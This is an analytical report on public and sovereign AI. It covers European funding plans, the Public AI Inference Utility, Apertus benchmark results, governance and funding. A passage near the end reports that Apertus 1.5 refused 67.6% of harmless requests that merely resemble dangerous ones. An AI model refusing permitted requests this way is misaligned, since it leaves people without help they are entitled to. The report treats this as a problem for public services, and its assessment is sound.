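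Tarkowski and Sieker would start from needs that public bodies have documented. They argue that Europe lacks the resources to copy the United States or China, and that matching the strongest commercial models may be neither feasible nor desirable. Their plan combines a family of open general-purpose models with smaller ones for jobs such as translation. They want large data centres to serve many customers rather than a single big laboratory, and they want public money to maintain the software libraries that developers depend on. They expect followers to catch up more cheaply than before through distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

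The two plans are more alike than this suggests. Tarkowski and Sieker still want models "at or near the frontier", and they propose an international alliance to pay for them. Tan told the Financial Times that Apertus was not meant to compete with ChatGPT. The plans differ mainly in what would count as success. The joint company has to win customers from the big American and Chinese developers, while a European public model could justify its cost by serving, say, hospitals and courts well.

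Leicht thinks neither plan would be nearly enough if frontier AI gives its owners a decisive economic and military advantage and the United States might cut off its allies. In that case, he considers anything less than a country's own frontier system "sovereignty theatre". He estimates that such a system would cost about $500 billion over four years.

| Item | Leicht's estimate |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion |
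| Measures to keep public support, such as electricity subsidies | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Temporary computing | $25 billion |
| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Access to foreign AI agents | $3 billion |

Leicht warns that his computing figures could be far off, though he expects the order of magnitude to be right. His total is so far above $2 billion partly because it covers a whole laboratory for four years. Besides the final training run, a frontier developer needs computing for experiments and for the AI agents that do much of its programming. Governments that budget only for training a model will therefore not have enough money.

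He also argues against settling for a model a few months behind. If the United States withholds its best systems, a weaker one will not protect anybody, and followers will no longer be able to distil from the leaders. If the United States keeps selling access, importing is cheaper. This argument is persuasive about military and economic rivalry, but less so about public services. A benefits office needs a model that it can inspect and that a foreign government cannot switch off, but it may not need the best model in the world. Leicht accepts that follower models can provide secure access where the frontier does not matter, and can be trained on sensitive data. He also doubts that governments would ever pay for the full project.

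### The questions that divide them

Five disagreements lie behind most of these arguments, and evidence could narrow each of them.

1. **Must public models match the frontier?** Leicht's answer is yes for national security, while Tarkowski and Sieker think many public uses need much less. It would help to know whether schools and public offices that try a good open model stay with it or go back to a commercial one.
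2. **Will private supply lock users in?** Tan and colleagues expect companies to withdraw free access or tighten their terms. Lockwood sees a fiercely competitive industry whose staff often work more than 60 hours a week. If customers can keep changing suppliers cheaply, the case for a public competitor weakens.
3. **Can public bodies build and run AI?** *Airbus for AI* describes national laboratories that have powerful supercomputers but lack product skills, and whose models go unused. A successful training run would therefore settle only half of the question.
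4. **Who controls it?** The critics are most afraid of ministers, and the supporters of shareholders. The best evidence would be a real dispute in which a public body overruled the developers, or the developers successfully refused a minister's order.
5. **Can the funding last?** Lockwood asks what happens to a data centre full of chips when Congress fails to pass a budget. Tan and colleagues point to the ITER fusion project and the Galileo satellite system, which fell behind as governments argued over money. Leicht would make countries commit most of their resources at the start, in a form that they could not easily take back.

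## What the projects built so far show

In its 2024 white paper, the Public AI Network surveyed existing public AI projects and wrote "None, Yet" in four places. It knew of no public dataset of expert knowledge, no public marketplace for AI applications, no public AI utility and no "Doctor AI" to give free medical advice. Since then, a nonprofit has opened a service that it calls a utility, and Swiss researchers have published some of the missing data. The main public projects have not yet produced a marketplace or a free medical advice service.

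### What has filled the gaps

The network used "expert datasets" to mean the carefully prepared material that companies such as Scale AI sell to model developers. The closest public equivalent comes from Apertus, a family of open models that the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL develop with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a release that includes the 3.7 million text conversations the developers used to teach the model to follow instructions, and a collection of better and worse answers to the same questions. Other AI models wrote and graded many of those answers. The data could save another laboratory a lot of work, but it contains little knowledge from practising doctors or engineers.

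The Swiss team plans to explore specialised versions of Apertus for health, law, climate and education, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). Exploring a health version is still far from providing a medical service. Developers mostly find public models on Hugging Face, a private platform.

The projects that the network listed as working examples in 2024 are at different stages:

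- **National AI Research Resource (NAIRR):** The US pilot began in January 2024 and was due to last two years. In 2025 the National Science Foundation asked for proposals to run a longer-term operations centre.
- **Empire AI:** New York's governor announced this university computing consortium in 2024 with more than $400 million, of which the state would pay up to $275 million and private donors much of the rest.
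- **CalCompute:** California passed a law in 2025 to plan this public computing cluster, but the state has to fund the planning before it can start.
- **SEA-LION:** AI Singapore, which dates from 2017, still develops these models. It has adapted Apertus, among other models, as Liip's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype* notes.
- **Swiss AI Initiative:** The group behind Apertus had more than ten million hours of chip time committed to it in 2024, enough to run over 1,100 chips for a year.

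SEA-LION's use of Apertus is the best sign so far that one country's public model can save another country work, which is the kind of sharing the network had hoped for.

### The Public AI Inference Utility

The Public AI Inference Utility opened on 2 September 2025, the day the Swiss team released Apertus. A nonprofit team called Public AI runs it, with Metagov as its fiscal sponsor. The service offers a chat page for the public and an API that developers can use in their own software. It runs existing public models on donated computing power and does not train its own.

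In its first week, Public AI counted more than 15,000 users, 300 developers and 40 volunteers, with computing from partners in five countries. The partners included Amazon, the Austrian site of the cloud company Exoscale and the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany. The service has since added Spain's ALIA models and EuroLLM, a European multilingual model. Jourdan, Bailón Humpert and colleagues reported in *How Public AI delivers sovereign LLM inference on AWS and Intel* that it had "thousands of active users daily" by June 2026. They all had reason to present the service well, since Joshua Tan leads it and the others work for Amazon or Intel. Even if accurate, the figure is very small compared with the audience of a commercial chatbot.

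Public AI's *Behind the scenes* (2026) gives the best cost figures. Amazon provided about $124,000 in credits to run 24 high-end chips in Zurich for three months. The team planned for about 2,500 simultaneous users, half the peak it attributed to the launch of Meta's Llama 3. The credits lasted much longer than expected, partly because the team grouped requests to keep the chips busy. When the credits ran out, Intel helped move the smaller Apertus model from specialised AI chips to cheaper ordinary processors, which still belonged to Amazon.

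That account gives costs but no income, and a rough calculation shows how hard it would be to cover those costs with fees. LLMBase's *Model Comparison* page lists the original 70-billion-parameter Apertus at $0.82 per million tokens, with a token averaging about three-quarters of an English word. At that price, users would have to buy about 151 billion tokens in three months to cover $124,000, or roughly 330,000 tokens a day for each of 5,000 daily users. Even if the real cost were a third of the planned one, each person would need to use 110,000 tokens a day, far more than ordinary conversation takes. The service would probably need business customers that process documents in bulk.

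The utility does best on public access. Anyone can use the smaller Apertus 1.5 model without an account, and the code for the chat page is open. Developers paid nothing at first, but Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, now lists a price of $0.11 per million tokens for the smaller original Apertus, which most schools and small firms can afford.

Its public accountability is weaker. People can inspect and copy the code and propose changes, but this does not give them a vote on how the service runs. Every request also passes through an Amazon filter that blocks prohibited topics. Under the white paper's definition, the public should be able to overrule the choice of those topics.

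Permanence remains the service's weakest point. Amazon's credits were temporary, and the service needed another sponsor's help to keep running after they ended. Sponsors also get publicity in return. Conversations that ran on the Zurich machines carried a line crediting Amazon, and for an Amazon event the team moved most of its traffic to those machines so that Amazon's staff could demonstrate the cluster. This didn't harm users, but it shows how a donor's wishes can affect even a small technical decision.

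### How capable the public models are

The Swiss institutions released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Swiss AI's page for the smaller model, *Apertus-v1.5-8B*, reports that it was trained on 19 trillion tokens of text and other data, and the larger model on 17 trillion. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token, which comes to about 7 × 10²⁴ operations for the larger model.

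Xu and colleagues compared it with other open models under the same conditions. They turned off "thinking", the optional mode in which a model works through a problem before answering. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, GPQA contains difficult science questions, and SwitzerlandQA covers Swiss topics.

| Model | Developer | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | SwitzerlandQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
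| Apertus 1.5 70B | Swiss public institutions | 56.4% | 32.1% | 69.8% |
| EuroLLM 22B | European research consortium | 49.1% | 32.1% | 66.3% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Allen Institute for AI (nonprofit) | 66.0% | 35.3% | 61.4% |
| K2-V2 70B | University in Abu Dhabi | 73.3% | 54.2% | 71.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 71.1% | 58.5% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Alibaba | 81.9% | 61.8% | 74.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | 84.8% | 72.1% | 77.8% |

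Each GPQA question has four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%. Apertus scored not far above that, and turning on its thinking mode lowered its score slightly. Google's model is less than half the size of Apertus and beats it even on questions about Switzerland. The gap to the best open-weight models is probably wider, because Xu and colleagues compared Apertus only with models of similar size or smaller.

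The best closed models are further ahead. LLMBase gives a GPQA score of 93.5% for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, against 27.2% for the original Apertus. GPT-5.5 was running at its highest reasoning setting, which makes the comparison slightly unfair, but a lower setting would not close the 66-point gap.

The open-weight models that are only a few months behind the leading closed ones come from companies such as Alibaba and Google, which have their own chips, staff and user data. People who think public AI can keep up often cite these models, but a government's ability to download them doesn't show that it could have built them. The Swiss model, Apertus, is much further behind. Meta's Llama 3.3, released in December 2024, still beats Apertus 1.5, which came out 19 months later, on 17 of the 19 tests that Xu and colleagues report for the larger models.

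Public builders also depend on the companies they are trying to catch up with. The Swiss team used Alibaba's Qwen models to generate synthetic speech for training and to critique Apertus's answers. If companies stopped releasing open models, public laboratories would lose some of their tools as well as the models they can fall back on.

A state-backed university in Abu Dhabi developed K2-V2, which is as open as Apertus and has the same number of parameters but scores 22 points higher on GPQA. Public money can evidently buy a better model than Apertus. The Swiss team also works under limits that most companies avoid, such as leaving out material whose owners have objected to its use, even if they objected after it was collected.

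Imanol Schlag, one of the Swiss project's leaders, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". His team wants to build a transparent foundation that other organisations can use. That is a sensible aim for a research programme, but it leaves the white paper's proposal for a direct competitor to OpenAI untested.

Apertus is strongest where companies have little reason to invest. One example is translation into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh, the smallest of Switzerland's four national languages. Bilingual judges rated translations from German without knowing which model had produced them. The small Apertus 1.5 scored 77.1 out of 100, against 3.5 for the larger EuroLLM and zero for a Mistral model of similar size. The judges were the developers and people they knew, but bias alone is unlikely to explain such a large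 difference. The result is good evidence for the network's claim that public models can serve neglected languages.

Other results are a concern for public services. The larger model refused 67.6% of a set of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, up from 2.9% before the later stages of training. Some of those refusals were reasonable, so the increase matters more than the rate itself. The model also gave false answers to 59.6% of the short factual questions its developers asked. A benefits office would need to connect it to reliable documents and check its answers.

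The safety tests are relevant to the dispute about open access. Xu and colleagues write that Apertus's limited ability is the main protection against its misuse, because anyone who downloads the model can remove its refusals. A public model near the frontier would not have that protection.

OpenEuroLLM, a European Union project to build open multilingual models, has so far reported more progress on data than on a finished model. Its first-year update (OpenEuroLLM, 2026) describes MixtureVitae, a training dataset made from permissively licensed material, which the project says matches or beats well-known datasets with looser copyright rules. If other laboratories confirm this, European builders will have less reason to blame copyright rules for weak models, though they will still need computing power and staff.

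### Whether customers are trapped

The Public AI Network forecast that cheap AI services would come to trap their users. Two years is too short to test this fairly, because investors may accept losses for longer than that. ChatGPT's large market share does not show that its users are trapped, since they may have stayed because they liked it.

A chatbot for the city of Zurich is a small example of how easily an organisation can change models. Liip's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model* (2026) describes ZüriCityGPT, which answers questions about the city from a fixed collection of documents. The chatbot ran on one OpenAI model for most of July 2026 and moved to a newer one on the last day of the month. In August, Liip tested Apertus on the same documents. Switching between two models from one company is easier than switching to a rival's, but the test suggests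 that an organisation can try a rival model without rebuilding the whole service.

The Inference Utility has a similar problem, which shows that a public service can become dependent on a supplier much as a private customer can. It runs its models with open-source software and has sent requests to Exoscale and Jülich as well as Amazon, so it can move much of the work elsewhere. But it has also used Amazon's systems for logins, databases and safety filters. Replacing those would take time, and Public AI describes the login system as troublesome even to set up.

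Prices do little to settle the question. Public AI's price of $0.11 is low for a small model, but donated computing supports it, and the model is no substitute for customers who need a stronger one. Better evidence would be the price of the same quality of service over several years and the number of customers who tried to leave.

### Who is in control

California has gone furthest in writing down who should have a say. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) creates a 14-member group to design CalCompute. The Secretary of Government Operations, whom the governor appoints, chooses four members from universities and national laboratories and four technical experts. The speaker of the state assembly chooses three from labour organisations, and a senate committee chooses three from public-interest groups such as consumer advocates.

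Workers and consumers have seats under this arrangement, but the governor's appointee can pick a majority of the members. The group only designs the cluster, and the law asks it to try to place CalCompute within the University of California, whose governing board would then have more influence over daily decisions. The appointment rules don't show how well this would resist political pressure, which would become clear only in an actual dispute over who gets computing time.

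Apertus is under firmer public control than most open models because public institutions developed it on a public supercomputer. Schneier on Security's *Rewiring Democracy Now* contrasts this with the Allen Institute, which is just as open but relies on Google and Nvidia for computing and does not answer to the public. In practice, according to the technical report, the Swiss team publishes a charter of principles for the model, and an AI judge criticised the smaller model's answers against that charter in the last stage of its training. The model followed the charter better when it criticised itself, but this lowered its mathematics scores by about 3%, so the developers chose a Qwen model as the judge.

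That was a choice between the model's values and its abilities, and the engineers made it. They deserve credit for explaining it, since a private laboratory would probably have kept it secret. But publication lets outsiders object only after the decision, which doesn't meet the white paper's third test of accountability, that the public has ultimate control.

Even transparency can decline between versions. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin grades the summaries of training data that European law requires from developers. It gave the original Apertus an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, but its *Apertus v1.5* gives the newer version a C and a C+. These grades apply to the summary, and the Apertus team also publishes a full list of its datasets, so the model itself may be as open as before.

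### How long the money lasts

The largest new source of money is Current AI, a nonprofit launched at France's AI summit in early 2025. France gave it €100 million, and the Ford and MacArthur foundations, Google DeepMind and Salesforce also contributed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI*, puts total commitments at more than $400 million and the target at $2.5 billion over five years. The donors expect no financial return, which fits the white paper's condition that early funders should not be able to take over later. But Google DeepMind and Salesforce sell AI products that a successful public option might compete with.

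Current AI's $400 million consists of commitments, and in July 2026 it had only just started to spend. Spread over five years, the money comes to $80 million a year. The whole sum is a fifth of what *Airbus for AI* proposes spending to train a single frontier model. It could pay for a lot of datasets, translation tools and hosting, but not for a competitor to OpenAI. At the price of the Zurich machines, it would keep the Inference Utility running for centuries.

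Joshua Tan, who co-wrote the white paper and heads the Inference Utility, is also Current AI's interim technology chief. The same small group has helped write the case for public AI, run its best-known service and guide the technical work of one of its largest funders. This makes cooperation easier, but it also means praise from one of these projects for another is not independent evidence.

The Swiss project looks more secure because it belongs to institutions that existed long before it. CSCS (2026) expects regular updates over the coming years, and the official roadmap lists Apertus 2.0 for 2027. Continued funding may depend on whether people use Apertus. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* describes one practical use. Officials in the canton translate confidential documents between Italian, German and other languages, and the canton has installed a translation tool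 that runs Apertus on its own systems, so it controls both its data and the software.

Evidence of wider demand is harder to find. The page for the smaller Apertus 1.5 model showed 2,443 downloads in a month, compared with 170,000 in January 2026 for a version of the nonprofit OLMo 3. Download counts exclude people who use a hosted version, and having to share contact details before downloading Apertus puts some people off. Even so, according to the article Liip published, Oleg Lavrovsky of the Apertus team acknowledged that questions remain about how far the model's potential has turned into actual use.
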